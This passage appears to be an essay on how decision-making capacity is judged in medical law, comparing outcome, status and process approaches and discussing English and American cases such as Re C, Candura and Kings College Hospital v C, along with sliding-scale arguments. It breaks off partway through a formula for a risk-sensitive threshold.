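# Process and Outcome Standards for Judging Decision-Making Capacity

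## Capacity and three ways of judging it

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Doctors, social workers and judges assess it when they doubt whether someone can decide for themselves about medical treatment, money or where to live. If the person has capacity, their decision stands, however foolish it looks to others. If they lack it, someone else decides for them, in English law according to their best interests. An assessor can judge capacity by the choice itself, the kind of person making it, or the way the person arrived at it. Most modern law requires the third approach. Lawyers, psychiatrists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether that rule is right and whether assessors follow it.

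In medicine the question arises through informed consent, the requirement that a doctor obtain a patient's agreement before treating them. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) lists three conditions for valid consent: the doctor has disclosed the appropriate information, the patient has chosen voluntarily, and the patient is competent. Agreement from someone who lacks capacity does not authorise treatment, and a doctor who relies on it may be sued for treating without consent. A refusal from such a person does not bind the doctor, though the doctor may take it into account.

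The US President's Commission, a federal body that studied ethical problems in medicine for the President and Congress, explained in *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982) why consent should depend on capacity. It argued that informed consent rests on the premise that patients do best when they understand their situation and take part in deciding. For some patients this premise is false, and a doctor who followed their instructions could injure them and defeat their own long-term aims. An assessor can therefore err either by taking a decision away from someone able to make it or by letting someone make a decision they lack the capacity to make.

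Some writers use "competence" for a court's finding and "capacity" for a clinician's. *Constructing Competence* (Berg, Appelbaum and Grisso, 2006) does so because in most American jurisdictions only a court can declare a person incompetent. Appelbaum's review for the *New England Journal of Medicine* treats the words as synonyms, since neither doctors nor lawyers keep to the distinction. Doctors settle most cases without a court, and Appelbaum thinks sending every doubtful case to a judge would probably bring both the medical and legal systems to a halt.

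Capacity is specific to a decision, and a general verdict on the person is usually a mistake. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs England and Wales, a person lacks capacity "in relation to a matter" and "at the material time". English judges had long worked this way. The Law Commission, the official body that proposes reforms to the law of England and Wales, observed in *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision-Making* (1991) that judges regarded marriage as a simple contract that requires little understanding and a complicated will as requiring more. Capacity can also fluctuate. Fever, lack of oxygen or sedation may remove it for a day, so Appelbaum advises doctors to assess a patient at least twice, at different times, before finding incompetence, and to treat whatever is clouding the patient's mind.

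Appelbaum opens the review with the hard case of a 75-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes and disease of the blood vessels in her limbs. She is in hospital with a gangrenous ulcer on the sole of her left foot, and the surgeons recommend amputation below the knee. She refuses, saying that she has lived long enough and would rather die with her body whole. Her internist of 15 years has watched her grow more confused over the past year and thinks she now seems depressed.

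### What a person must be able to do

Most clinicians break capacity down into four abilities, which Appelbaum and Grisso set out in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988):

- Expressing a choice: the patient can state a preference and hold to it long enough for doctors to act on it.
- Understanding: the patient can take in the relevant information and put it into their own words.
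- Appreciating: the patient accepts that the information applies to them, including the illness and the likely results of each option.
- Reasoning: the patient can compare the options and reach a conclusion that follows from their own starting points.

Berg and colleagues examined how American cases and statutes use these abilities. Courts and legislatures combine them differently but require understanding most often. A patient who can only express a choice will rarely meet their standards.

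The English test also has four parts. Under section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act, a person cannot make a decision if they are unable to do any one of the following:

- understand the information relevant to the decision;
- retain that information, if only for a short period;
- use or weigh it as part of the process of deciding;
- communicate the decision by any means.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call this a "functional" test because it looks at the decision-making process itself. The government expected the communication criterion to matter only rarely, mainly for people with locked-in syndrome, and a patient who can blink for yes and no does not fail it. The inability to decide must also come from an impairment of, or a disturbance in, the functioning of the mind or brain.

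The English list does not include appreciation as a separate ability. Berg and colleagues had already criticised the Law Commission's 1995 proposals for this, because the ability to "use" information seemed to cover both logical processing and the recognition that the information concerns oneself. They cited a Minnesota man who refused treatment for schizophrenia because he believed that he was not mentally ill and that his brain had been "blackened". Such a man may repeat every fact correctly and argue logically from his belief. An American assessor would record a failure of appreciation, while an English one has to fit the same failure under "use or weigh". Much of the later argument is about how much that phrase covers.

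The lists affect how doctors judge. In one study that Appelbaum describes, five physicians watched videotaped assessments and agreed about the patients' competence little more often than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). When researchers gave physicians specific legal standards to apply, kappa rose to 0.46. Even at that level, the judgment of many patients' competence would still depend on which doctor assessed them.

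### Outcome, status and process

The Law Commission, drawing on the President's Commission, distinguished three approaches to capacity. Each would deal differently with the woman who refuses amputation.

Under the outcome approach, the assessor judges capacity from the content of the decision. A choice that clashes with the assessor's values, or with conventional wisdom, is by definition incompetent. An assessor who agreed with the surgeons would find the woman incapable if she refused, without needing to ask about her confusion or her mood. If she consented, the same assessor would find her capable, even if she thought the surgeons only meant to change the dressing. Another assessor, who thought amputation was cruel for a tired woman of 75, would accept her refusal.

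In the outcome test, "outcome" means what the woman chose, not what happens to her afterwards. She may die of infection within weeks, or the ulcer may heal against all expectation, but neither event can settle whether she had capacity, because the question is what she was able to do when she decided. (Psychologists use the term outcome bias for rating a decision as worse because it turned out badly.) The foreseeable consequences of her choice do matter, because under the Act they are part of the information she must understand. She therefore has to grasp that she will probably die if she keeps the foot.

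On the status approach, the assessor judges capacity by a group the person belongs to, such as an age band, a diagnosis or the residents of a particular ward. The woman would be capable as an adult but incapable as a patient with early dementia, whether she was choosing lunch or refusing surgery. According to Appelbaum, roughly half of patients in hospital with acute schizophrenia, and 20 to 25% of those admitted with depression, have an impairment in at least one element of competence. A rule that all depressed inpatients lack capacity would therefore be wrong about most of them.

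Status rules remain in use where a society wants a predictable line that is easy to apply, as with the voting age. The President's Commission kept a presumption of incapacity for children under about 14. The Mental Capacity Act rules out any finding of incapacity based merely on age, appearance or condition, but it also requires an impairment of the mind or brain. Diagnosis therefore still matters in English law, where a disorder is necessary but not sufficient for incapacity.

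Under the process approach, which the Law Commission called the "function" approach, the assessor talks to the woman. Appelbaum suggests asking what she believes is wrong with her, what she thinks will happen without treatment, and what makes refusing better than the operation. If she says that the foot is dying, that the infection will probably kill her, and that at her age she would rather die than lose a leg, she has capacity and the surgeons must not amputate. If she refuses because she thinks the foot is only bruised and will be better by Sunday, she lacks capacity, because she does not appreciate her condition. Appelbaum concludes that she is competent if she can communicate her decision, understand her condition, appreciate that she is likely to die and weigh the options, and that neither depression nor mild cognitive impairment rules this out.

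The Law Commission judged that by 1991 the process approach had "by far the greatest informed support", and English law mostly followed it in theory. Parliament later adopted it in the Act, along with a rule that an unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity. The Law Commission also thought that professionals probably often applied the outcome and status approaches in everyday practice. It cited only an American book on avoiding malpractice claims in long-term care, so this is better read as an informed suspicion than as a finding.

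### The five tests of 1977

The outcome approach was once openly treated as an alternative to the others. *Tests of competency to consent to treatment* (Roth, Meisel and Lidz, 1977) listed five tests then in use for psychiatric patients, including a "reasonable" outcome. The five tests give different results when applied to the woman.

| Test | The woman who refuses amputation |
|---|---|
| Evidencing a choice | Passes, since she has clearly said no |
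| "Reasonable" outcome of choice | Fails, if the assessor thinks a reasonable patient would have the operation |
| Choice based on "rational" reasons | Depends on whether wanting to die with an intact body counts as a rational reason |
| Ability to understand | Depends on whether she could follow an explanation, given her confusion |
| Actual understanding | Depends on whether she has in fact followed the explanation she received |

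Roth and colleagues found that the circumstances of a case determined which tests assessors stressed and which they played down. The Law Commission, citing their work, wrote that assessors set a low test for patients who accept a treatment whose benefits outweigh its risks, or refuse one whose risks outweigh its benefits, and a high test for patients who choose the other way. An assessor can thus judge capacity by the choice itself without applying the "reasonable outcome" test by name, for example by requiring actual understanding from a patient who refuses a treatment but only a "yes" from one who accepts it.

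Roth and colleagues did not think better drafting would fix this. They compared the search for a single test of competence to the search for the Holy Grail, and argued that judgments of competence reflect social bias as much as law and medicine.

Appelbaum and Grisso built on this list but left out the reasonable outcome. Berg and colleagues defend the omission on two grounds. First, an assessor will usually measure reasonableness by what most patients choose, which biases the test against unpopular choices. Second, consent protects autonomy, which concerns how a person decides, so a bad choice can be as autonomous as a good one. The English medical lawyers Ian Kennedy and Andrew Grubb took a milder view, which the Law Commission recorded in a footnote. They thought the outcome could demonstrate capacity in a particular case but did not define it.

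The other tests still had the same difficulty after one was struck from the list. The Law Commission warned that doctors could interpret the reasoning requirement very subjectively. A doctor who could not accept that a wish to die intact should outweigh survival might report that the woman's reasoning had failed, when she and the doctor only disagreed about what matters.

### The President's Commission

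Five years after Roth and colleagues published their list, the President's Commission distinguished the outcome, status and functional approaches in chapter 8 of its report and expressly rejected the outcome approach. It gave its reasons in chapter 3. A test based on "objectively correct" decisions would transfer the decision from the patient to someone else and overlook how much people differ over what is good for them. It would also be so imprecise that professionals could apply it selectively to get the result they wanted. At the opposite extreme, the Commission would not accept a bare expression of preference as proof of capacity where the decision could harm the patient, because a preference may rest on a serious mistake and so defeat the patient's own goals.

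Instead of these tests, the Commission looked for the ability to understand and communicate information, to reason about the choice, and to compare the options using reasonably stable values and goals. It considered this a judgment that an informed layperson could make, not a medical diagnosis. A patient who has these abilities but uses them badly keeps the right to decide, and the professional's duty is to help them understand the facts better.

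The content of the choice still matters in this scheme. A highly idiosyncratic decision should alert professionals to possible incapacity, but does not prove it. A doctor's belief that a decision is unreasonable is "the beginning—not the end" of the inquiry. On this view, the woman's refusal gives her internist good reason to assess her, but not yet to override her.

This kind of alert goes off mainly when people refuse treatment. The Commission acknowledged that doctors seldom question the capacity of coherent adults who accept their advice, and that neither agreeing nor disagreeing with a doctor settles whether a patient has capacity. It still found the practice generally satisfactory, because a substitute decision-maker would usually defer to the doctor too, so an inquiry would take time and rarely change the treatment. The Commission said this was a practical argument. As a result of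 the practice, a confused patient who agrees to an amputation will probably never face the questions put to the woman who declines one.

The Commission also looked beyond the reasoning process and compared the choice with the person's own values. It would find incapacity only where people cannot make decisions that promote their well-being in line with their "previously expressed values and preferences". The assessor therefore considers whether the choice fits the person's underlying values and how far it serves their well-being as they see it. The internist's 15 years of acquaintance with the woman are useful evidence here. If she has always dreaded mutilation more than death, her refusal fits her values. If she has fought for every extra month and now wants to die, the doctor should find out what has changed. As under the outcome approach, the assessor examines what she chose, but judges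 it by her own standards. The Commission noted, however, that some goals may be so idiosyncratic that they themselves raise doubts about capacity.

The Commission also let the required level of capacity vary with the stakes. When the consequences for well-being are substantial, the assessor needs to be more certain that the patient has the necessary capacity. When they are minor, the patient may need less capacity, and the assessor may look less closely. The Commission's example matches Appelbaum's patient: someone might be able to decide about a relatively inconsequential drug but not about the amputation of a gangrenous limb. The Commission did not separate requiring stronger proof of ability from requiring more ability. Appelbaum requires more ability. Because the woman's choice is a matter of life and death, she must perform relatively well on all four criteria before her doctors accept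 her refusal.

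## The case for judging only how the choice is made

The President's Commission rejected the outcome approach but let an assessor compare a choice with the patient's own values and look more closely when more was at stake. A stricter version of the process approach allows neither. The assessor asks only whether the person can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. The decision itself counts neither for nor against them, and refusing a treatment requires no more ability than accepting it.

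Supporters of this view hold that capacity is the only condition for the right to decide. In *Re T* (1992), the English judge Lord Donaldson held that a capable adult may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". Mr Justice MacDonald quoted that passage at the start of his judgment in *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015), which concerned a woman who refused dialysis. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), a judge of the Court of Protection, which hears capacity cases in England and Wales, added that a capable patient does not have to justify the decision to anyone. The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) made the same idea a guideline for assessors, who are to consider a person's decision-making ability and "not the outcome of the decision they want to make".

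### How the unwise-decision rule became law

The Law Commission's *Mental Incapacity* project began after several bodies, chiefly the Law Society, complained about the existing law. In 1989 *Re F*, a case about sterilising a woman with a mental disability, drew public attention to the fact that no relative or court could make a medical decision for an adult who lacked capacity. The judges let doctors treat such patients out of necessity, in the patients' best interests, but this left each doctor to decide whether a patient lacked capacity. The Law Commission warned in 1991 that a doctor might be tempted to find incapacity in someone who could follow a broad explanation, and that nobody might raise the question of capacity unless the patient actively objected. Old age psychiatrists who discussed the consultation in *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision Making* (1992) also preferred the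 process approach, because it lets people exercise their autonomy as far as possible.

In its final report, in February 1995, the Commission objected that the outcome approach "penalises individuality and demands conformity at the expense of personal autonomy" (quoted in Boyle, *Is the Wisdom of a Person's Decision Relevant to Their Capacity*). People would lose the right to decide because their preferences were unusual, and could keep it only by choosing as the assessor would.

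Ten years passed before this became law. According to the background notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the Government published a policy statement in October 1999 and a draft Bill in June 2003, and a joint committee of both Houses of Parliament reported on the draft that November. The committee pressed for a statement of principles in the Act itself, and the Government agreed. Section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* accordingly contains five principles, of which three govern assessment:

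- Everyone must assume that a person has capacity "unless it is established that he lacks capacity".
- Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help, without success.
- Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision".

Under the presumption of capacity, whoever alleges incapacity must prove that the person probably lacks capacity, so the person keeps the right to decide if the evidence is evenly balanced. Judges applied the presumption long before the Act. In *Re T*, the court accepted that shock, fatigue, pain or drugs could rebut it, as The Independent's *Decision on treatment did not cover emergency* reported.

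The unwise-decision rule is less strict than the pure process view. MacDonald read the law as making the outcome of a decision "not relevant" to capacity, and an Australian judge took the same position in 2018. Boyle objects that the word "merely" only stops an assessor from basing a finding of incapacity on the unwise choice alone. Lord Donaldson defended choices made for no reason, but in the same judgment he allowed that an unusual choice might "tip the balance" when there were other grounds for doubt. Boyle seems to be right about the wording. Parliament ruled out the outcome as a sufficient reason for finding incapacity, and anyone who wants to rule it out altogether needs arguments that do not depend on the statute. Much of the material for those arguments comes from three court cases.

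### Mrs Candura's leg

Rosaria Candura was a 77-year-old widow in Massachusetts with diabetes and gangrene in her right foot and lower leg. Surgeons had removed a toe in 1974 and part of the foot in November 1977. In April 1978 her doctors recommended amputating the leg without delay. She agreed, then withdrew her consent on the morning of the operation. In May a doctor who had known her for many years persuaded her to consent, but she soon changed her mind again. Her daughter asked a court to appoint her guardian so that she could consent for her mother. The judge granted the request because he was not satisfied that Mrs Candura had reached her refusal by a rational process after considering the medical alternatives.

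The Massachusetts Appeals Court reversed the order in *Grace R. Lane vs. Rosaria Candura* (1978). The court accepted that Candura's mind wandered and that her sense of time was distorted. But she was alert when questioned about the operation, and she had explained her reasons to some of the people who asked. She had been unhappy since her husband died, did not want to burden her children or live as an invalid, and doubted that another operation would cure her when the earlier ones had not. The court found no evidence that her confusion affected her ability to understand that she was choosing death over life. It contrasted her with a patient in a Tennessee case who wanted both to live and to avoid amputation, and did not appreciate that she had to choose.

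Two psychiatrists disagreed about whether she was competent. Dr Kelley thought she was not, partly because he regarded any unwillingness to accept life-saving treatment as suicidal. The court concluded that by a "rational choice" he meant the medically rational one. Dr Zeckel thought she was competent and attributed the disagreement to "a personal philosophy type of thing". He believed in giving people the benefit of the doubt about their own lives, and he thought Kelley was more protective.

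Mrs Candura is a difficult example for the process view. One of the four clinical abilities is keeping to a choice long enough for doctors to act on it, but she changed her mind at least twice more in the weekend before the court's hearing ended, consenting on the Saturday and refusing on the Sunday. The court thought her wavering understandable in someone who had already been through surgery and now faced life without being able to walk. It also noted that nobody had questioned her competence until she withdrew her consent, and it approved the hospital's readiness to operate if she agreed again.

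### Mr C's foot

The patient in *Re C*, decided in October 1993 and reported in 1994, had paranoid schizophrenia. According to The Independent, he was 68 and had spent 30 years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. When his foot became gangrenous, a surgeon advised amputation below the knee and thought he had little chance of surviving without it. Mr C refused but was willing to accept other treatment. According to University Hospital Southampton, the surgeon would not amputate without unequivocal consent. The surgeon instead cut away the dead tissue and grafted skin over the wound, and the danger to Mr C's life passed. His solicitor then asked the hospital to promise not to amputate later without Mr C's consent. When the hospital declined, Mr C applied to the High Court for an injunction.

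Mr Justice Thorpe divided the decision into three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it by balancing risks and needs. Mr C had grandiose delusions. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University's teaching summary, *Re C*, he believed he had an international medical practice. An assessor using a status test would have found him incapable on that basis, and so might one who thought a man with delusions about medicine could not be trusted to decide about surgery. Thorpe asked whether the illness had left Mr C without sufficient understanding of the nature, purpose and effects of the proposed amputation, and found that nobody had shown this. Mr C had understood the information, believed it in his own way and made a clear choice, which The Independent's law report describes as a sincerely held conviction. According to *Re C (Refusal of Medical Treatment)*,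 a summary by the London barristers' chambers 4PB, the injunction barred any hospital from amputating the leg without his written consent.

Mr C's recovery made Thorpe's task easier, because the immediate danger had passed by the time he ruled. Thorpe's three stages nonetheless became the basis of the modern test. The Court of Appeal reworded them in 1997, and the Act's test comes from that version. It requires a person to understand, retain and use or weigh information, but belief is no longer a separate stage.

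### Ms C's dialysis

The woman in the 2015 case, whom the judgment also calls C, had built her life around her looks, men, money and what she called a "sparkly" lifestyle. In the year before the hearing she had been treated for breast cancer and had lost a long relationship, her business and her home. In September she tried to kill herself with an overdose, which injured her liver and kidneys and left her needing dialysis three times a week. A liver consultant put the chance that her kidneys would recover at 85 to 95%, but at below 20% if they had not recovered within three months. By then nearly nine weeks had passed. Without dialysis she would probably die within five to ten days. She refused to continue, and the hospital asked the Court of Protection to declare that she lacked capacity.

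The hospital conceded that she could understand and retain the information and communicate a decision, and argued only that she could not use or weigh the information. Two psychiatrists agreed. They thought she could not accept her good prognosis or picture a future in which she had recovered, and they tentatively attributed this to a personality disorder. A third psychiatrist thought she had capacity, but his report gave no reasons and did not mention that she had taken a strong opioid about two hours before making the remark that best supported his view.

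MacDonald therefore worked through the medical records and her family's evidence. Her rejection of the prognosis looked less rigid once he compared it with what doctors had told her. The day before one refusal, for instance, a doctor had said nobody could predict how long recovery would take or how complete it would be. On other occasions she had acknowledged that she might get better and said she did not want to wait for it. She also had reasons that did not depend on her prognosis: pain, exhaustion, the fear of lifelong dialysis, and the prospect of being old and poor. MacDonald concluded that she had considered the prognosis and given it no weight, which is different from being unable to weigh it. He held that the person deciding determines how much weight a fact deserves.

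The judgment depends on that distinction, which is hard to draw from a single conversation. A patient who has dismissed the chance of recovery and a patient who cannot take it in may give a doctor the same answer. MacDonald could tell which she was because he had weeks of notes, two visits by a representative of the Official Solicitor (who acts for vulnerable people in court), and accounts from her two daughters. A doctor on an ordinary ward will often have much less evidence.

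He described the case as finely balanced and open to several reasonable interpretations, so it mattered that the hospital bore the burden of proof. He also said that, had he found her unable to weigh the information, he would have struggled to attribute this to a disorder, because her thinking might equally have been that of a "strong willed, stubborn individual with unpalatable and highly egocentric views".

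### Arguments for leaving the choice out

If refusing treatment proved incapacity, patients would lose the right to refuse by using it. Mrs Candura came close to this position, since her doctors accepted her competence while she agreed with them and doubted it when she stopped. This argument defeats any test that treats every refusal of medical advice as proof of incapacity. It has less force against a milder test that disqualifies only refusals no sensible person could make, since patients could still refuse a great deal of treatment. But few people need a court to protect refusals that their doctors find sensible. Most patients who end up before a judge are there because their refusals look senseless, and the milder test would take the right away from them.

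A second argument is that people value different things. MacDonald warned that judging the merits of a refusal would demand conformity in a society that tolerates a range of views on the matter. An Illinois court made the same point in 1965 in the case of a woman whose religion forbade the treatment her doctors proposed. The judges would not interfere, even if they thought her beliefs "unwise, foolish or ridiculous". Ms C's case tests this argument harder, because most people can respect a religious scruple but few sympathize with her values. A principle that protected refusals based on faith but not on vanity would mostly protect the values that judges already admire.

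The appeal to different values, however, covers only values that are the person's own. If depression had made Ms C despise an ordinary life, diversity of opinion would be no reason to defer to her. On this point the court relied on her daughters, who testified that she had put looks and money first for as long as they had known her and had always said she would not let herself grow old. Their evidence was persuasive, but using it meant comparing her choice with her long-held values, a comparison the strict view is supposed to exclude. A defender of the strict view can say that the evidence bore only on whether she was able to weigh the facts, not on whether she had chosen well. That fairly describes what MacDonald did, but the distinction is thin, and some critics think that "use or weigh" conceals a value judgment whether the court finds the person able or unable to do so.

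Doctors can tell a patient how likely her kidneys are to recover, but they know much less about what recovery would be worth to her. One patient's daughter, V, explained that for her mother recovery meant regaining her "sparkle", which her mother thought she was too old to do, so news about her kidneys did not address her concern. In Mrs Candura's case, Dr Kelley took her unwillingness to discuss the operation with him as a sign that she could not face it, while Dr Zeckel got her to explain her reasons. Ms C told her doctors more or less depending on whether she thought they were on her side.

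Patients can be wrong about their own futures too. Mrs Candura had never lived without a leg, and Ms C was judging the rest of her life from a hospital bed a few weeks after a suicide attempt. Assessors who do not know what a patient's life is like have good reason not to replace her valuation of it with their own, but that does not make her forecast accurate. The process test can partly address this, since a doctor may tell the patient how others in her position have fared and ask whether she has understood.

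The argument from equal treatment starts from the fact that adults without a psychiatric diagnosis can refuse treatment, ruin themselves or take up dangerous sports without anyone asking them to show that they have weighed the decision. Ms C was once treated this way. When she had breast cancer, she would not discuss the benefits and risks of chemotherapy, wanted nothing to affect how she looked in a bikini, and refused a drug because it made her fat, but nobody seems to have questioned her capacity. Less than a year later, one of the psychiatrists wanted evidence of a "balanced, nuanced, used and weighed position", which MacDonald thought set the bar too high. Few people could provide such evidence for the largest decisions of their lives. The Law Commission had warned in 1991 that strict criteria could deny patients the freedom to act irrationally, even if they knew what they were doing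 and why.

Doctors had reason to change their view of Ms C, because by then she had tried to kill herself and would die without treatment. Some writers argue that higher stakes justify asking for more ability. The process rule also does not ensure equality by itself. Boyle points out that two people with the same abilities can end up with different rights, because doctors seldom assess patients who agree with them. The English requirement of an impairment adds another inequality, since a person who cannot weigh information loses the right to decide if an impairment causes the inability but keeps it if they have no impairment. The argument shows that an assessor should not hold a patient to a standard that ordinary people would fail, but if applied without limit, it would count against assessing anyone.

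Predictability is the weakest of the arguments. Under an outcome test the verdict depends on the assessor's own values, as Dr Zeckel admitted about his disagreement with Dr Kelley, so patients cannot know in advance whether their choices will stand. But Ms C's doctors also disagreed, and they were applying a process test. In the eight weeks before the hearing, several doctors recorded that she had or appeared to have capacity, one thought it was not clear-cut, and two psychiatrists then found that she lacked it. A published list of refusals that count as showing incapacity would give more predictable results, and a rule based on age or diagnosis would be more predictable still. Predictability is therefore a reason to prefer clear rules of any kind over an informal outcome test, in which each assessor decides privately which choices show incapacity.

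### Patients who pass the test and die

The main objection to the strict view also comes from Ms C's case. She had recently tried to end her life, psychiatrists had diagnosed a personality disorder, and she had a good chance of recovering. MacDonald accepted her wish to achieve her original goal of ending her life as evidence that she was weighing the information. An opponent can argue that the test examined how she handled information, but that her illness, if she had one, had changed what she wanted. A depressed patient may understand every fact, reason without error, and still reach a conclusion she would have rejected six months earlier. If she passes the test, the doctors must let her die, even though she might later have been glad to survive.

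Defenders reply that the process test takes illness into account. An illness that stops a patient believing her diagnosis, or seeing that she must choose, can leave her without capacity, and Mr C's delusions would have counted against him if they had extended to his foot. The test also does not protect refusals of every kind of treatment. The Law Commission observed that most patients detained under the Mental Health Act 1983 could be given treatment for their mental disorder without their consent. The court recognised Mr C's right to refuse amputation, but that right did not exempt him from psychiatric treatment.

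The rule also allows people to keep arguing against a refusal that they must respect. MacDonald closed his judgment by saying that Ms C's doctors could go on trying to persuade her and should keep offering dialysis. Persuasion had worked before. In late September, she agreed to dialysis that she had refused earlier that day, after her father and a friend had spoken to her and staff had spent an hour going over her condition and her chances. In early November, another doctor told her that she could be out with a drink in her hand by Christmas, and she agreed to "give it a go" but then changed her mind.

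The Act requires further support before anyone finds that a person lacks capacity. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* suggest putting the person in comfortable surroundings or bringing in an expert to help them express their views. Doctors may also delay the finding, but High Court guidance from 2002, summarised by 4PB, requires them to resolve any doubt about capacity as soon as possible. In the meantime, they may care for the patient according to their view of her best interests, but they may not use the doubt to indefinitely delay acting on a capable patient's refusal. In the case that produced the guidance, the judge awarded damages to a patient whom a hospital had treated unlawfully for months.

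These measures help most when there is time, and Ms C had little. Even with them, some patients will listen to everything, accept the help and still refuse. Had the court found that Ms C lacked capacity, it would then have had to decide whether forced treatment was in her best interests. Her kidney specialist explained that if she resisted, treatment would involve sedating her almost to unconsciousness at least once every five days and inserting a new tube into a large vein each time she pulled one out. That is a reason for caution about compulsion, though strictly it has no bearing on whether she had capacity.

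She had died by April 2016, according to the case note *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and Another*. Nobody can know whether she would have been grateful for forced dialysis, and defenders of the process rule need not claim that she would not have been. They accept that assessors will sometimes find capacity in a patient whose choice was caused by illness, but consider this a lesser wrong than sedating a capable woman every few days because her reasons horrified people. The presumption of capacity commits English law to the same preference when the evidence is as evenly balanced as it was in her case.

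## The case for asking more when the stakes are higher

A doctor who thinks the strict process view let Ms C die too easily can require more of the usual abilities, or better proof of them, when a mistake could kill the patient. This does not require going back to judging her choice. Writers on capacity call this approach a sliding scale, meaning that the riskier the choice, the more the patient has to show before others must respect it.

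The President's Commission recommended something like this in 1982, and two philosophers on its staff, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, later defended the idea at length. The ethicist James Drane published a simpler version with three levels in 1985. Culver and Gert (1990) reproduce it in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* in order to attack it.

| Level | Medical situation | What the patient must show |
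|---|---|---|
| One | The treatment has high benefit, low risk and few alternatives | Awareness of the situation, and assent |
| Two | The diagnosis is doubtful, the treatment is somewhat dangerous or may not work, or there are alternatives | Understanding of the options, and a decision based on it |
| Three | The patient's choice is dangerous and runs against professional and public opinion of what is rational | Reasons that connect the medical issues to the patient's own values |

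On the third level the reasons need not be scientific or widely shared, but they cannot be "purely private or idiosyncratic". The 75-year-old woman with the gangrenous foot would probably be on level two if she agreed to the amputation and on level three if she refused. At the other end of the scale, Drane would let a severely demented patient authorise an antibiotic but not refuse it, as Schöne-Seifert (2017) points out in *Patients' Decision-Making Competence*.

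Buchanan and Brock, in *Deciding for Others* (1989), replaced the three situations with a comparison. The assessor estimates the benefits and risks of the patient's choice and of the alternatives. If the choice is substantially better than the alternatives, the patient needs little ability; if it is about as good, a moderate amount; if it is substantially worse, a great deal. Berg and colleagues find this persuasive, partly because refusing treatment is sometimes the best course. A dying patient would need little ability to decline a burdensome last operation but might need a lot to insist on having it.

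Berg and colleagues explain that a single legal standard low enough for most adults to pass may be too lenient when the danger is great, while one high enough to exclude everyone who is seriously impaired will also exclude people who could manage the decision in front of them. Buchanan and Brock therefore vary the standard with the stakes. They think the assessment has two purposes, respecting self-determination and protecting well-being, and they concede that there is no uniquely correct way to balance them.

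Some defenders present a risk-sensitive standard as a protection against paternalism. Roberts (2018), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, argues for one on the ground that a test of competence fails if it denies authority to people who ought to have it. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, worries that a single fixed threshold would require doctors to examine every patient, including those whose capacity nobody had reason to doubt. That worry seems overstated, since a legal presumption of capacity already spares most patients an examination.

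### More ability or better proof

Suppose a doctor could score a patient's understanding and reasoning out of 100. One way to ask more when the stakes are higher is to raise the pass mark, say from 50 for taking an antibiotic to 80 for refusing a life-saving operation. Another is to keep the pass mark at 60 for every decision but require the doctor to be surer that the patient is above it when the decision is dangerous. A patient who certainly scores 70 may refuse the operation under the second approach but not under the first. More evidence would not help her meet the first standard, because the doctor already knows she scores below 80, but it could help a patient whose score is uncertain meet the second.

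Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications that argued for or against the sliding scale. Of these, 22 supported requiring more ability for riskier choices, 12 supported requiring only stronger evidence of capacity, and 7 rejected both. All 12 in the second group appeared in 1990 or later, after Drane, Buchanan and Brock had set out the ability version. None of the critics attacked the demand for stronger evidence, and many adopted it so that the stakes would count without changing what capacity is.

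The ethicist Ian Wilks doubted that the two versions really differ. He argued that a teacher who sets an easier exam has lowered the standard rather than checked the same standard less carefully. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, answers that the teacher must decide what counts as having learned the material before writing an exam to detect it. If a student passes an easy exam without having learned the material, the exam is inaccurate, but the definition of learning has not changed.

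Wilks also gave the best-known argument for the ability version, which is that a mediocre acrobat may be competent to walk a tightrope with a net but not without one, though the acrobat's skill is the same in both cases. Rob Lawlor, another defender, borrows a comedy routine in which an inquisitor offers people cake or death. He suggests that someone might have enough ability to choose cake but not enough to choose death.

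Schöne-Seifert replies that the acrobat faces two different tasks. Walking a wire without falling off takes more skill than walking it with some falls, so the mediocre acrobat is competent only at the second. On this view, the right comparison is with the decision to do without the net, which requires judging one's own skill and the danger of falling. Pugh objects that not getting hurt is part of walking a tightrope well but not part of deciding for oneself. People may smoke while knowing that it is bad for them, and others respect the choice without thinking it the safest one.

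Some of the scale's appeal may come from confusing danger with difficulty. Schöne-Seifert quotes a clinical paper in which a mildly demented patient can decide about an antibiotic for a urinary infection but not about complex neurosurgery with an uncertain trade-off between length and quality of life. The neurosurgery is both riskier and harder to understand, so the example doesn't show which of these should count. A strict process test already covers difficulty because, as Berg and colleagues note, a more complex procedure gives the patient more information to understand. The scale adds a further requirement only when a dangerous choice is easy to understand. Pugh gives the example of Joe, who needs a simple and safe operation to remove an early cancer. Refusing may kill him, but he can understand refusal as easily as consent.

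### The threshold as a formula

Pugh takes the justification for demanding stronger proof of capacity from a 2022 editorial by the philosopher Thomas Douglas. An assessor can make two mistakes: honouring the choice of a patient who lacks capacity, or overriding the choice of one who has it. A stricter test produces fewer mistakes of the first kind and more of the second. Douglas argues that the first mistake is more harmful when a patient refuses treatment that would help, so there is reason to be stricter about refusals.

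Let *H* be the harm of honouring an incapable choice, *A* the wrong of overriding a capable one, and *p* the probability that the patient has capacity. If the doctor honours the choice, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*. If the doctor overrides it, the expected wrong is *p* × *A*. Honouring the choice is at least as good when (1 − *p*) × *H* is no greater than *p* × *A*, which rearranges to:

*p* ≥ *H* / (*H* + *A*)

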